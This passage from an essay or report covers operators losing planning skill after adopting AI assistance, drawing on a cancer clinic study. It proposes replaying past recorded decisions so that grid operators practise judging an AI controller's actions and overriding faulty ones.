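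Planning took 15 per cent less time and the plans were slightly better, so the system was a success by the usual measures. But one planner who used to draw up three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's. A senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three of the seven planners said they had become slower or less proficient at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without AI, they managed but took longer than they used to.

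People's knowledge of the AI's weak points also varied. Veterans seemed to know when to distrust it, while some newer staff felt safe even in complex cases. This knowledge may be lost when the veterans leave, much as Bainbridge expected manual skill to be.

Most of this evidence is self-reported, and the exercise without AI was informal. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) warns that professionals may not notice how much skill they have lost and often play down the loss, so the interviews could understate the problem. But staff who feared for their jobs had a reason to stress the value of human skill. Ehsan and colleagues had no comparison group and did not test the staff's skill before the system arrived.

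None of these studies took place in a control room. A grid company could collect better evidence cheaply by having operators solve the same kinds of simulated overload without AI help before it installs the AI controller and every few months afterwards.

### Replaying past decisions as training

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, says that bringing back the practice the AI displaced is, in principle, a straightforward remedy for lost skill. Some of the cancer clinic's staff did this on their own initiative. One made a plan without the AI at least once a week. Another had colleagues guess what plan the AI would produce before running it, and whoever came closest won a coffee.

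A service that restores past states could turn both ideas into a regular exercise for grid operators:

1. A trainer picks a recorded decision and restores the situation at 16:00, with the forecast the operator had at the time.
2. The operator chooses an action and predicts what the AI controller did.
3. The service reveals the controller's action and simulates both.
4. The operator compares the results, then sees what demand actually did that evening.

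Choosing an action exercises the operator's own skill, and predicting the controller's choice tests how well the operator understands the controller. The comparison gives feedback that daily work rarely provides. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) cites an analysis by de Véricourt and Gürkan showing that people who supervise an AI may never learn whether it is better than their own judgement. An operator who accepts the switching doesn't find out what the 30 MW change would have done, but a replay can estimate the effects of both.

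Replay also gives operators experience of rare faults. Suppose a fault occurs twice a year and five operators share the shifts equally. Each operator would see it once every two and a half years on average, but all five could practise on a recording of it within a week.

The trainer has to choose the share of faulty decisions in the replays carefully. If half are faulty, operators may come to expect faults and override too many sound decisions in real work. If only one in 100 is faulty, as in real work, an operator who does ten replays a month will see a fault about once every ten months. A sensible compromise is to include more faults than normal and tell operators how rare faults are in real work.

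The closest thing to a test of this idea also comes from the cancer clinic, where Ehsan and colleagues added a display showing who had done what in similar past cases, when and why. Staff said that seeing colleagues override the AI helped them resist following it blindly and sharpened their manual skills, but nobody measured either effect. Staff also read about past decisions instead of making them again, so this was not a test of replay itself. Managers could not see the display, and staff could mask their names. A control room would probably need similar protection, or operators might avoid overrides that a trainer could later show to everyone.

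During replay, operators don't practise noticing that something is wrong, because the trainer has already picked the decision. Replay cases can also become outdated when the controller is updated. After an update, the trainer should rerun the old cases with the new controller and drop or relabel those it now handles correctly. Otherwise, operators will learn to watch for faults that no longer exist.
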